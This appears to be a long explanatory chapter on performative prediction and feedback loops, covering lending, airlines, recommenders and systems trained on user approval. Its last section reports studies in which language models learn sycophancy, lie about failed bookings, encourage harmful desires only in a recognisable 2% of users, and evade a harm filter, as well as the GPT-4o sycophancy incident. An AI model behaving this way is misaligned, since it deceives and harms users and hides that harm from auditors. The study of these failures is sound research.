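The condition does not involve the quality of the stable model. Perdomo and colleagues showed that every stable model lies within a distance 2Lε/γ of every optimal one, where L is the most that the loss can change when a data point moves by one unit. For the coin, with slopes limited to between 0 and 0.5, that distance is 0.4. The stable and optimal models are 0.33 apart, which is within the bound, but the bound would allow them to be at nearly opposite ends of the range.

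### When the stable model is the worst one

In *Outside the Echo Chamber*, Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) constructed a case in which the only stable model has the highest performative risk of any model. The data point z always equals εθ, and the loss is −βθz + (γ/2)θ². When β = γ = 1, the loss equals ½(θ − z)² − ½z².

That formula would suit an imaginary shop that wants accurate sales forecasts and high sales. Let θ be the forecast and z the sales, both in hundreds of units. The shop has room for at most 100 units and stocks whatever it forecasts. Fuller shelves attract more customers, so it always sells 80% of its stock.

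The shop forecasts 100 and sells 80. It updates the forecast to 80 and sells 64, then forecasts 64 and sells 51. The ratio εβ/γ is 0.8, so the theorem guarantees that this process converges, and it converges to zero. At that point the forecast is perfect, but the shop has nothing on its shelves. Its performative risk is 0, which is worse than the −0.30 it had when it forecast 100. In this construction, retraining leads to the worst model when the ratio is between one half and 1, and to the best model when the ratio is below one half. Above 1, the forecasts would grow, because a shop that sold 120% of its forecast would raise the forecast every time.

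Each update looks like an improvement when the developers make it. In the week when the shop sold 80 units, a forecast of 80 has a loss of −0.32, compared with −0.30 for the old forecast of 100. Once the shop acts on the new forecast, its loss rises to −0.19. A manager who compared losses from one deployment to the next would see them getting worse, but might well blame falling demand. After the process had settled, a newly arrived manager would see only accurate forecasts.

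Miller and colleagues compare a stable classifier to an echo chamber, where hearing their own ideas repeated reassures people, but they can't tell whether those ideas are reasonable outside it. Their construction shows how bad a stable model can be, but it doesn't show that stable models are usually bad. In the coin example, retraining lowered the loss in every round.

### A claim that the model's own data cannot refute

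In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that accurate economic forecasts are generally impossible, because people can react to a public forecast in ways that make it false. In 1954 Herbert Simon, and separately Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, used fixed-point theorems to prove that some forecasts can influence events and still come true. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) gives an efficient method for finding such forecasts.

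His method can achieve multicalibration, meaning that predictions match outcomes on average within many groups of people as well as overall. It works no matter how predictions influence outcomes, as long as the outcomes stay within a bounded range and the features don't change. But he proves that for yes-or-no outcomes, a predictor that is multicalibrated against a set of rival models is performatively stable with respect to that set, meaning that none of the rivals would have a lower squared loss on the data the predictor produces. Better calibration methods therefore lead to stability rather than optimality, and a stable predictor's "optimality cannot be refuted on the basis of the data that it induces".

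Forecasts can pass calibration tests and still have a high loss. For example, an event might happen with probability p + 0.01 if the forecast p is at most 0.5, and with probability p − 0.01 if the forecast is higher. No single forecast is exactly right, but a forecaster can alternate at random between 50% and slightly more than 50%, and the event will then happen about half the time. These forecasts pass every calibration test that varies continuously with the forecast, with an error as small as the forecaster chooses. Their loss is about 0.25, the highest that any forecast could have. If the forecaster predicted 0%, the event would happen 1% of the time and the loss would be 0.01.

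An organisation can check whether a deployed model is stable by retraining on that model's log and seeing whether anything changes. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* that this can't show whether the model is optimal, because that requires knowing how other models would perform on the data those models would produce.

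At the stable slope, the school records pass rates of 66.7% and 33.3%. It would record the same rates if μ were 0.167 and predictions had no effect, in which case the stable model would also be optimal. More years of data from the same model would not distinguish between the two explanations, but records from earlier models would, provided that nothing else at the school had changed. When the slope rose from 0 to 0.1, the stronger group's pass rate rose from 60% to 64%, which gives a performative strength of 0.4. A school that had deleted its old records, or merged them into one training set without noting which model was in use, would have lost this evidence.

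Miller and colleagues propose a deliberate version of this comparison for cases where the data shift in proportion to the parameters. The developers first estimate the distribution map from the data that different models produce, then choose the parameters with the lowest estimated performative risk. In the coin example, they would choose the slope of 0.5, which is right only if the school wants a low loss.

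### From a stable model to a useful one

Three gaps separate a stable model, which retraining leaves unchanged, from one that benefits people. The theory of performative prediction mainly addresses the gap between the stable model and the optimal one. In the coin example, the stable model has a loss of 0.222 and the optimal model has a loss of 0.200. The theory's theorems give conditions under which this gap is small, and its algorithms search for the optimal model.

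The optimal model can still miss the intended goal, because the theory takes the loss as given and the loss may not match that goal. In Perdomo's example, a forecast of 0% makes the event very rare and a forecast of 100% makes it nearly certain, yet both have a loss of 0.01. If the event is a stroke, the first forecast prevents almost every case and the second causes almost every case. Developers can avoid this by putting the goal into the loss. Perdomo mentions a loss equal to minus the outcome, which would favour whichever model makes a desirable outcome most common. The mathematics can handle such a loss, but developers have to choose it, and if the recorded outcome is only a proxy for the goal, the loss will again not match the goal.

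A model can also fit well without helping people, as at the radiotherapy centre. The school's stable model fits perfectly, but 33.3% of the weaker group pass under it, compared with 40% under the first model, which predicted 50% for everyone. Anyone who knew the distribution map could calculate this harm, because the map contains the outcomes under both models. But performative risk doesn't include that comparison, so even a reliable estimate of it would not show that the school's predictions had lowered this group's pass rate by 6.7 percentage points.

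### Airline seats

Operations researchers had already described a similar trap in airline pricing in *Models of the Spiral-Down Effect in Revenue Management* (Cooper, Homem-de-Mello and Kleywegt, 2006). In their models, an airline sells the same seats at a high and a low fare, and holds some back for late customers who will pay the high fare. It sets the number it holds back, called the protection level, from past high-fare sales. But some customers would pay either fare and take the cheaper ticket when they can, so high-fare sales depend on how many cheap tickets the airline offers.

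When an airline offers more cheap tickets, flexible customers buy them and high-fare sales fall. If the airline ignores this effect, it can start a spiral in which it concludes that fewer people want expensive tickets, reserves fewer seats for high fares and offers still more cheap ones.

In an earlier summary of the work, Kleywegt, Cooper and Homem-de-Mello (2004) give a worked example with 100 seats and fares of 1 and 0.7. At these fares, under Littlewood's rule, a standard method in the industry, holding back one more seat is worthwhile if the chance of selling it at the high fare is above 70%. The airline believes that an average of 75 customers want only cheap tickets and that 75 more, who arrive later, want only expensive ones, so by the rule it should protect 70 seats. In fact, on average, 50 customers want only cheap tickets, 50 want only expensive ones, and 50 flexible customers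 arrive between the two groups. The best protection level is therefore 95 seats.

The airline's wrong model initially has it protect 70 seats, which by a rough calculation brings in about 91 per flight, compared with about 97 at the best level. The airline then begins to learn from its sales. In this example, most high-fare customers buy only after the cheap tickets have gone, so high-fare sales rarely exceed the number of protected seats. Under Littlewood's rule, the airline should choose a level that high-fare demand exceeds on 70% of flights. High-fare sales exceed whatever level it chooses on fewer flights than that, so it always appears to be protecting too many seats.

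Kleywegt and colleagues simulated an airline that slightly adjusts the number of seats it protects after each flight. Even when the airline started by protecting all 100 seats, the number fell towards zero, the worst possible value, over some 2,000 flights. Revenue at that point is about 71, roughly a fifth less than if the airline had kept protecting its original 70 seats and ignored the data. They write that spirals can occur even when the airline's records of high-fare demand include the customers it turned away.

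At the bottom of the spiral, the airline forecasts that it will sell almost no expensive tickets, and it is about right. But on each flight, about 50 people who would have paid the full fare find the aircraft full. Unlike a bank, which never sees how rejected applicants would have repaid, the airline can see its revenue falling. But the fall is slow, and the airline can easily explain it from the same sales data by concluding that customers have stopped wanting expensive tickets.

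The model's inventors call it stylised, and the example doesn't measure how much any real airline lost. They note that some practitioners already knew of the effect and that Boyd and colleagues had demonstrated it by simulation in 2001.

### How much depends on the assumptions

The theory may describe few real systems, and much of the evidence for this doubt comes from the survey by Kehrenberg and colleagues. They know of no distribution map collected from real deployments. Most experiments start with a real, static data set and add an invented rule for how people react. In the basic framework, people respond to the model's exact parameters, which most of them could never find out. The data also settle completely before the next retraining, whereas loan applicants might take years to adapt. Variants of the theory relax some of these assumptions, for example by letting people adapt gradually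 or react only to the predictions they receive.

The objection weakens the convergence theorem most. As Perdomo notes, the theorem does not cover the very common case where staff act when a prediction crosses a threshold. A tiny change in a prediction can then cause a large change in outcomes, so no finite sensitivity ε exists.

Suppose a school gives extra lessons to pupils whose predicted chance of passing is below 50%. In one group of similar pupils, 40% would pass without the lessons and 60% with them. The model predicts 40%, the pupils get lessons and 60% pass. The developers retrain the model, which now predicts 60%, so the next year's pupils get no lessons and 40% pass. Retraining never settles, and the model is wrong by 20 percentage points every year. The theorem fails here, but that helps the school because such a large and regular error is hard to miss.

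Now suppose the school reserves the lessons for pupils with a predicted chance of at least 50%. If the model predicts 60%, the group gets the lessons and 60% pass. If it predicts 40%, the group gets no lessons and 40% pass. Both models are stable and perfectly calibrated, and both have a loss of 0.24, the lowest available, so both are performatively optimal. But the first produces 50% more passes than the second, and the school will keep whichever model it starts with.

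The warnings about stable models therefore don't depend on smooth reactions. They are also claims about what can happen, so one valid example is enough to establish each. The missing field data are needed to estimate how often deployed systems settle on a bad stable model.

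## Recommenders: clicks gathered only on what was shown

Recommender systems are an obvious source of such field data, because they continually retrain on people's reactions to their own output and the companies that run them can experiment on millions of users. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca, 2026) describes the usual design, in which a model estimates how likely a user is to click on, watch or buy each item, and the system shows the items with the highest scores. The system logs the user's responses, and developers use the log to train the next model and often to test it.

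The specified objective is engagement, the collective name for these responses. The intended goal is harder to define, because the company wants revenue and its users want something worth their time, for which a click is only a proxy.

### How the feed shapes the log

Users can respond only to items the system has shown them, which causes exposure bias. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026) report in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* that one of China's largest short-video apps shows a typical user about 400 videos a day out of billions. If a user has never clicked on a video, it is most likely because they never saw it.

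Recommenders share the lender's problem of selective labels, and developers often add to it by counting a missing click as a sign of low interest. A lender, by contrast, knows which applicants it rejected and can leave their repayment blank. *The Diversity Paradox Revisited* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2026) describes a standard method called BPR, which learns by contrasting the items a user has consumed with those the user has not. BPR therefore treats an item the system never showed as less attractive than one the user clicked.

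Position bias arises because people notice items at the top of a list more than those further down, whatever their quality. *Beyond Raw Engagement* (Guo, Tong and colleagues, 2026), a paper on Netflix's recommenders, points out that a good title can get a low click rate only because a newer model places it badly. The strength of the bias depends on the layout. The Chinese app fills the screen with one video at a time, so users at least briefly consider each one.

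Recommendations can also change what people like. Mollabagher and Naghizadeh (2025), in *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users*, model a user whose opinion x lies between −1 and 1. After each click, the opinion becomes a weighted average of the user's original opinion x₀, the current opinion and the recommended item u:

x_new = αx₀ + βx + (1 − α − β)u

Suppose a user starts at −1, the system keeps recommending items at +1, and α and β are both 0.3. If the user clicks every time, the opinion moves to −0.2, then to 0.04, and settles at 0.14. The gap between the user and the recommended items shrinks from 2 to 0.86. In the model, a smaller gap means a higher reward for the platform, so the same recommendation brings a higher reward at the end than at the start. Training can therefore reward a system for causing such shifts. An analyst who saw only the later records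 would find a user mildly in favour of the recommended view and no sign that the user had started at the opposite extreme.

When users in this model skip an item, their opinion drifts back towards where it began, so people can limit the change by skipping more items. But they then supply fewer clicks, so a growing share of the logged clicks comes from people who skip less. The model is theoretical and doesn't show how strongly real users react.

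### Testing a new model on old clicks

The most direct way to compare two recommenders is an A/B test, which randomly assigns each user to one of them. Developers often use a cheaper offline test instead. They hide some logged clicks from the new model and check how highly it ranks the items that received those clicks.

A hypothetical music app shows two songs on each visit. Its current model always puts song A first and song B second, and never shows song C. Every listener looks at the first song, but only half look at the second. Listeners who look at a song click on A 20% of the time, on B 25% of the time and on C 40% of the time. In 1,000 visits, A gets 200 clicks, B gets 125 and C gets none. The developers compare three models by counting how many of those 325 clicks went to the song each model would put first.

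| Song the model puts first | Share of logged clicks it matches | Clicks on that song in 1,000 live visits |
|---|---|---|
| A (same as current model) | 62% | 200 |
| B | 38% | 250 |
| C | 0% | 400 |

The offline test ranks the three models in the reverse of the correct order, so the copy of the current model wins. Position bias explains why A beats B. If the analysts know that only half the listeners look at the second song, they can double B's 125 clicks and find that B is the better choice. This correction, called propensity weighting, can't fix C's score, which is due to exposure bias, because an item with no chance of appearing has no clicks to weight.

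Stoecker, Bayer and Weber (2025), in *Bias Mitigation for AI-Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, note that feedback on recommended items can distort both the training data and the test data. They cite a survey of research on popularity bias in which 115 of 127 studies relied on offline tests that ignored model updates. In their own review, they found 24 papers on remedies tested over repeated rounds or on live users. Of these, 54% reported only performance measures, most often click-through rates or ranking scores.

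A live test of the three music models would rank C first, which is correct if the goal is clicks, but it would not measure whether listeners were glad they had clicked.

### Do clicks reveal what people want?

The case for trusting clicks is that people know their own tastes and can close the app whenever they like. If they keep watching, they presumably prefer watching to anything else they could be doing. Economists call this inference revealed preference.

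Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, set out conditions under which the inference from longer sessions to happier users holds. In their model, each item is worth v̄ on average to a user who is still interested, and the time spent on it would be worth W elsewhere. After each item, the user stays interested with probability q. A user who decides deliberately will visit only if v̄ is at least W, and will leave as soon as the interest ends, after 1/(1 − q) items on average.

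They compare the opposite case to a party guest who has eaten nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. The host may conclude that the guest wants more, when the guest is hoping that someone will take the bowl away. To represent this, they split the user into an impulsive "system 1" and a deliberate "system 2". After each item, system 1 moves the user on to the next one with probability p, before system 2 can decide whether to leave. Once interest has ended, the user therefore watches another p/(1 − p) worthless items on average. The net value of a visit is

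(v̄ − W)/(1 − q) − W · p/(1 − p)

With v̄ = 1.6, W = 1 and q = 0.8, making the content more compulsive has these effects:

| Chance that impulse takes over (p) | Average session, in items | Net value of a visit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 3 |
| 0.50 | 6 | 2 |
| 0.67 | 7 | 1 |
| 0.75 | 8 | 0 |
| 0.80 | 9, if the user came | −1 |

Engagement rises at every step while the user's benefit falls. In the last row the user stops visiting, because system 2 decides whether to visit and can foresee how the session will go. Kleinberg and colleagues use this to explain why some of the heaviest users suddenly delete their accounts.

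A different improvement could produce the same rise in engagement. If p stays at 0 and content that holds people's interest longer raises q from 0.8 to 0.875, the average session also lasts eight items, but each visit is worth 4.8 instead of 0. A platform that tracks only average session length can't distinguish the two changes. The platform in this model wants only to make its users happy, so the mistake comes from how it interprets their behaviour, not from a profit motive.

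Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck (2024), in *Recommendation and Temptation*, apply a similar idea to the choice between items. Each item has some enrichment, its real value to the user, and some temptation, its immediate appeal. Users choose whatever has the highest weighted average of the two, and their options include things outside the platform. When they rate an item afterwards, they put more weight on enrichment, because rating involves more reflection than choosing. In this invented example, enrichment has a weight of 0.3 in choices and 0.8 in ratings:

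| Option | Enrichment | Temptation | Choice score | Rating score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documentary | 9 | 2 | 4.1 | 7.6 |
| Drama | 6 | 5 | 5.3 | 5.8 |
| Prank video | 2 | 9 | 6.9 | 3.4 |
| Scrolling through another app | 1 | 6 | 4.5 | 2.0 |

If the platform recommends only the documentary, the user goes to the other app and gets an enrichment of 1. If it recommends the drama and the prank video together, the user picks the prank video and gets 2. Recommending the drama alone is best, giving 6. Neither choosing items by clicks nor choosing them by real value works here.

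Ratings would help the platform see that the prank video is a poor choice, but users in the model rate only what they have watched, so the documentary, which would get the highest rating, gets none. Anwar and colleagues report that their method outperformed simpler ones on simulated data and on MovieLens, a set of real film ratings. Since nobody can observe enrichment directly, the result on real data depends on the assumption that ratings reflect enrichment better than choices do.

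### Twitter's ranking and its users' own answers

In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023), Milli, Carroll and colleagues measured the gap between engagement and stated preference on Twitter. In February 2023 they recruited 806 users in the United States. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown each person, and hid them from view. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from the accounts that person followed. Participants then saw both sets in random order and answered questions about each tweet, including whether they wanted to see tweets like it on Twitter.

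Overall, people rated the algorithm's tweets 0.06 standard deviations higher than the chronological ones, but they rated its political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower. Both differences were statistically significant. Earlier tests inside Twitter had found that the algorithm increased time spent on the platform, a clear improvement by that measure. The survey suggests that users saw little benefit overall and would have preferred different political content.

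The tweets the algorithm favoured may explain the political result. They expressed more anger than the chronological ones, by 0.47 standard deviations overall and 0.75 among political tweets. They were also more hostile to the reader's political opponents, and made readers feel worse about those opponents. These comparisons hold constant whom a person follows, so the difference can't be due only to people following angry accounts.

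The researchers also ranked each person's roughly 20 tweets by their survey answers and kept the ten they most wanted to see. This reduced anger and partisanship, but mostly by removing tweets from the other political side and tweets that attacked the reader's own side. Hostility towards opponents stayed about the same. Users' stated preferences are therefore also a flawed proxy if the intended goal includes healthy public debate.

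This study measures what people say they want, which is closer to welfare than clicks are but isn't the same thing. The participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general. Milli and colleagues also acknowledge that their baseline of chronological tweets was not free of the feedback loop. People tend to follow accounts that the algorithm has shown them, and users may learn to write what it promotes. The measured differences could therefore be smaller than the algorithm's total effect.

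### A bedtime reminder that kept people up

In the experiment by Luo and colleagues, the Chinese video app tried to reduce engagement. For about a week in spring 2022, it promoted short clips in which celebrities told viewers that it was late and they should go to sleep. The app randomly assigned 10% of its users to receive the promotion. Between 1 and 5 a.m., it raised the clips' ranking scores for these users until each had received one. The researchers compared 100,000 of these users with 100,000 from the control group.

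Late-night use rose by 14.75% and total use by 2.18%. Only 18.5% of the treated group received a clip, compared with 2.3% of the control group. The implied increase in late-night use was 93% for people who saw a clip because of the promotion. The promotion ended after the first week, but late-night use in the treated group was still 3.6% higher eight weeks later.

Luo and colleagues propose exposure bias as the explanation. The system had underestimated how much some users liked celebrity videos, so it rarely showed them any and rarely collected evidence that it was wrong. The campaign forced it to show them more. When users responded, the system learned from the new data and kept recommending related entertainment after the promotion ended. Over the following eight weeks, games did gain share in the feeds, while books lost it.

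Randomisation makes the increase in use convincing, but the explanation is less certain because the researchers did not randomise whether the system retrained. The lasting rise in the share of celebrity videos was only 0.6%, compared with 3.9% for games. People who had got used to staying up might also watch different things, which would change their feeds even if the system had not discovered any hidden taste. The effect is very large for a single clip of under 30 seconds and needs replication.

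The experiment measured use, but not how users slept or whether they were pleased with their new feeds. Luo and colleagues describe the result partly as an improvement, because the system became better at matching videos to users. But the campaign failed at its stated purpose, which was to reduce late-night use, and the operator could see the conflict because use went up instead. If the operator had promoted cookery videos and seen the same increase in use, it would probably have counted the campaign as a success.

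### Estimating what happens without a title

A title's clicks can also overstate how much it contributes, since people might have clicked on something else in its place. In the music app, song A gets 200 clicks in 1,000 visits. If the app removed A and moved B into first place, that position would get 250, so the app gets 50 fewer clicks there by showing A.

Guo and colleagues estimate this kind of difference for Netflix. Part of the system sometimes shows items other than its top choice and records the probability of each selection. From those records, analysts can estimate how much engagement would follow if an item were missing and the next-best one took its place. They compare items at the same position, which reduces position bias. For a system with several stages of selection, they estimate how much value an item adds when it is eligible to be shown and how often it is eligible, then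 multiply the two to get its overall contribution. A niche title may contribute little overall, but the first estimate can still show that it adds a lot when eligible.

To check the method, they compared its estimates with 11 A/B tests in which Netflix had removed rows of titles from its homepage. The check used only rows with at least 100 observations, and the estimates accounted for about 82% of the variation in the measured effects on engagement. This is good evidence that a company can recover some counterfactual outcomes from its log if it has recorded enough exploration.

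The framework and the tests that support it both measure engagement. If people watch a title compulsively and regret it, a more accurate estimate will assign that title more value. The method can also use a longer-term outcome, such as whether customers stay. In the model by Kleinberg and colleagues, retention would be more informative than session length because the user's deliberate system 2 decides whether to return. But their user keeps returning while the value of a visit falls from 3 to 1, so retention can reveal the harm only late.

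### A simulation of narrowing taste

Barlacchi and colleagues simulated two years of monthly retraining using data on Amazon purchases and Last.fm music listening. They tested eight recommendation methods and varied how often users accepted a recommendation, from never to always. Their main measure was how unevenly each person's consumption was spread over the items they had consumed, calculated with the Gini coefficient, a standard index of inequality.

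In the simulation, each group's consumption became steadily less even over time. Comparing groups only at the end would hide this decline and make recommendations look good for diversity, because Last.fm users who accepted more recommendations had spread their listening more evenly than those who accepted fewer. On Amazon, some methods showed a weaker version of the same pattern.

The researchers attribute the decline to the feedback loop, but their results support that only weakly. The decline occurred at every acceptance rate they simulated, including zero, where nobody follows a recommendation. At least part of it must therefore come from how they modelled people's own choices, which draw heavily on popular items and on each person's past purchases. The evidence for concentration across the whole market is stronger. With one method on the Amazon data, the Gini coefficient of total sales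 was 0.71 when nobody accepted recommendations and 0.95 when everyone always did.

This simulation measures neither engagement nor welfare. Someone who plays one favourite album all year hears a narrow range of music but may be happy with it.

### What engagement gets right

Clicks are still useful. They are plentiful and up to date, whereas platforms seldom have survey answers. The Twitter users did rate the algorithm's choices slightly higher overall. As the unwatched DVD shows, what people say they want can be a poor guide to what they will watch.

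*Impact of Rankings and Personalized Recommendations in Marketplaces* (2025) shows mathematically that personalisation can also have benefits. When goods are scarce, as with rented flats, a public ranking does not improve average welfare in the paper's main model because it sends everyone after the same few options. Personal recommendations still help by matching people to options that suit them. With digital content, which never runs out, both rankings and recommendations help.

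*Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (Uğurel and Yabe, 2026) summarises a large field experiment in which Donnelly and colleagues estimated the consumer surplus from personalised rankings, meaning the value that customers receive beyond what they pay. Personalised rankings produced substantial gains over showing everyone the same list of bestsellers, though some customers gained much more than others. Luo and colleagues cite the same experiment for the point that short-term gains in engagement often diverge from users' long-term welfare. The two findings are compatible, since a system can beat a bestseller list and still serve its users much less well than it could.

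The strength of the surplus figure as evidence depends on how people choose. Economists usually infer consumer surplus from purchases, assuming that people buy what is best for them. That assumption is reasonable for someone comparing products before paying, but much less so for someone watching whatever plays next late at night.

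## Systems trained on the approval of the people they influence

The feedback loops in lending and policing mislead the people who read the records, but ordinary retraining does not favour a model for causing these loops, because it treats the latest data as fixed. When developers instead reward a system for how people respond over time, it can score well by changing those people.

Suppose users rate every reply from an advice app. At first, 60% approve of a frank reply and 50% of a flattering one. But one flattering reply makes users like flattery more, and they approve of 80% of the flattering replies that follow. If the developers train the app only on the rating of the next reply to a new user, it learns to be frank. If they train it on the total over ten replies, it learns to flatter, because frank replies get 6 approvals on average and flattering ones get 0.5 + 9 × 0.8 = 7.7. The approval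 rate rises from 60% to 77%, and the developers would probably conclude that the advice had improved.

### Hidden incentives

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) is an early experimental study of this problem. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change in a system's input data that its own behaviour causes, much like the shift that performative prediction describes. Krueger and colleagues asked which training procedures lead systems to exploit it. They call an incentive hidden if causing the shift would raise the system's score but training does not lead to that behaviour, and revealed if training does.

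In one of two small tests, a learner predicts two random numbers each round. Both average zero, so the intended solution is to predict zero for both. But if the learner predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number loses all its variance in the next round and becomes trivially easy to predict. Predicting above 0.5 adds at least 0.25 to the expected squared error in the current round, but removes the first number's entire variance from the error in the next.

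In the other test, a learner plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Defecting always earns half a point more in the current round, while cooperating adds a full point to the next one. The researchers set the learner to maximize only the current reward, so it should defect. Cooperation would show that training had led it to act on the incentive to influence later rounds.

Simple learners almost always behaved as intended. Many failed when the researchers added population-based training, which runs several learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. A learner whose second prediction had drifted above 0.5 faced an easier task in the next round, so it could have a lower error when the learners were compared, and the procedure then copied it. The researchers had changed only how they searched for a low error, not how they measured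 it. Failures were more common with larger populations and more frequent comparisons.

A longer time horizon explains part of this. When a procedure that maximised the sum of recent rewards replaced population-based training, cooperation appeared only if the sum covered more than one round. But a short horizon did not always prevent cooperation. Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action, kept cooperating 80–90% of the time in three of five runs, even though it counted only the current reward. A learner that cooperates now probably also cooperated in the previous round, so the method can attribute the benefit of that earlier move to the current one.

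Krueger and colleagues then simulated a news recommender. Showing an article made users more interested in its topic, and users who disliked what they saw used the service less. With population-based training, the recommender predicted clicks more accurately and learned faster, but users' interests drifted further and the mix of users changed faster. The extra drift appeared only once accuracy passed about 60%, so testing a weak early version would not have revealed it. An operator who tracked only accuracy would have preferred the version that changed its users more.

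The researchers also tried a remedy called context swapping, which moves each learner to a different copy of the environment every round so that it can't benefit from changes it caused. This largely worked in the two small tests but not in the recommender. The recommender was a toy simulation in which the researchers wrote the rules for how articles changed people, so it shows what training can exploit but doesn't measure how strongly real news readers change.

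Later work is mostly about language models, where developers often reward approval directly. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare or rate a model's replies. Developers train a reward model to predict those judgments, then train the language model to produce replies that the reward model scores highly. The incentive to please the raters is therefore part of the design. One result is sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users or agree with them when a good adviser would not.

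### Training on simulated users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested what happens when the ratings come from users instead of paid raters. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model that Meta had already trained to be safe. A copy of the same model played the users and rated most of the replies, with OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini supplying the rest of the ratings. After each batch of conversations, the researchers trained the model towards highly rated replies and away from poorly rated ones, then collected new conversations with the updated model. They used about 128,000 opening situations in four settings:

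| Setting | What earned approval | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style talk | Support for a harmful desire, such as drug use | Encourage the desire |
| Booking help | No mention of a failed booking, which users couldn't see | Claim success or talk the user out of booking |
| Advice on a risky action | A pleasant experience after taking the action | Leave out the drawbacks |
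| Political questions | Agreement | Agree strongly, even with extreme views |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. Only the advice setting, which Williams and colleagues call unrealistic, closely matches Krueger and colleagues' concern, because there the model raises its later ratings by changing what the user does. In the therapy and political settings, the model exploits a preference the user already has.

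Not every user in distress would reward harmful encouragement, so the researchers also repeated the therapy experiment with only 2% of users doing so. The model learned to recognise those users from their background details and to encourage harm only with them. At first the details included hints that these users were gullible, but the model behaved the same way when the researchers removed the hints.

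This behaviour would barely affect averages. If the model misbehaves with 2% of users and an auditor reads 50 random conversations, there is a 36% chance that none involves an affected user. Published tests of sycophancy and toxicity also missed the behaviour. With 2% of users vulnerable, the trained model scored no differently from the original.

Two remedies had mixed results. Adding safety examples, even when they made up three quarters of the training data, did little to reduce the harm in therapy conversations but did improve scores on safety tests. Using another language model to filter harmful conversations out of the training data often helped. In the booking setting, the filter stopped the trained model from falsely claiming success, but the model learned to discourage users from booking instead, which was harder for the filter to detect.

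These experiments had no real users, and the researchers chose the rules that rewarded harmful replies. They show only that if a small, recognisable group rewards harmful replies, this kind of training can produce a model that identifies the group and responds to it differently. The same pattern appeared with a second family of models, including one more than three times as large.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

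On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, which 500 million people were using each week. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI's staff had decided that this behaviour was unacceptable. They changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

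OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on 29 April, blamed the model's sycophancy on too much focus on short-term feedback. Three days later, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) said the update had combined several changes that each looked beneficial alone, including an additional reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that the changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check, and that the ratings had probably amplified the shift. It called this an early assessment, and neither account includes an experiment that isolates the effect of the ratings.

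Before the release, the offline evaluations generally looked good. OpenAI had also given the new model to a small number of users in an A/B test that compared ratings, preferences and usage, and those users seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style and did not name sycophancy. None of the evaluations required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the model despite the testers' unease because users had responded well. It later called this the wrong decision.

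The A/B test may well have been accurate, since random assignment makes it unlikely that the new model happened to get more generous raters. But OpenAI used users' approval both to help train the model and to judge the test. A good result therefore showed that training had improved the model on the specified objective. Testing more users would have made that result more precise without testing whether the replies they approved of were good for them.

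The testers applied a different standard, a written description of how the model should behave. OpenAI has since committed to blocking releases based on such judgments even when A/B tests look good. We can't tell from one episode how often a tester's vague unease is right, and a company that always acted on it would also hold back some good updates. Users' ratings had some use too, since user feedback was among the signals OpenAI monitored in the days before it withdrew the update.

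### Hearts and goodbyes at Meta

Meta deliberately trained a chatbot on user approval and published the results. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, used the heart emoji that people can attach to a reply from Meta AI, which they call a Love Reaction. They trained a reward model to predict these reactions and combined it with separate rewards for helpfulness and safety. Then they randomly assigned users to one of three versions that gave the heart reward different weights:

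| Weight on hearts | Change in heart rate | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None (baseline) | None (baseline) | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

People often leave a heart at the end of a conversation, so replies that contain "bye" are twice as likely as average to get one. The trained models said goodbye more often and asked about half as many follow-up questions. With the highest weight, the model sometimes said goodbye on every turn, most often when the user's message was unclear.

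About one reply in 1,000 gets a heart, so in a million replies the highest weight produced about 280 more hearts and 20,800 more replies containing "bye". Even if each goodbye doubled the chance of a heart, the extra goodbyes would account for only about 21 of those 280 hearts. Han and colleagues think most of the increase in hearts comes from a more cheerful tone, and it is much harder to say whether that is a fault.

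Someone judging the trial by hearts alone would choose the version with the lowest helpfulness score. That score is also a proxy, because it comes from a reward model trained on the preferences of paid raters, who may not want what users want. But it still shows that the gain in hearts came with a loss that counting hearts would miss.

### Approval and what happens to the user

Randomised experiments can also measure how a reply affects the person who approves of it. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. The researchers randomly assigned each person to a sycophantic chatbot, which endorsed users' actions about as often as commercial models did, or a non-sycophantic one.

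People who talked to the sycophantic version rated its replies about 9% higher in quality. They also trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. But they were more convinced that they had been right, by about one point on a seven-point scale, and about 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. If the researchers had recorded only the quality ratings, their trial would have favoured the sycophantic version, as OpenAI's did.

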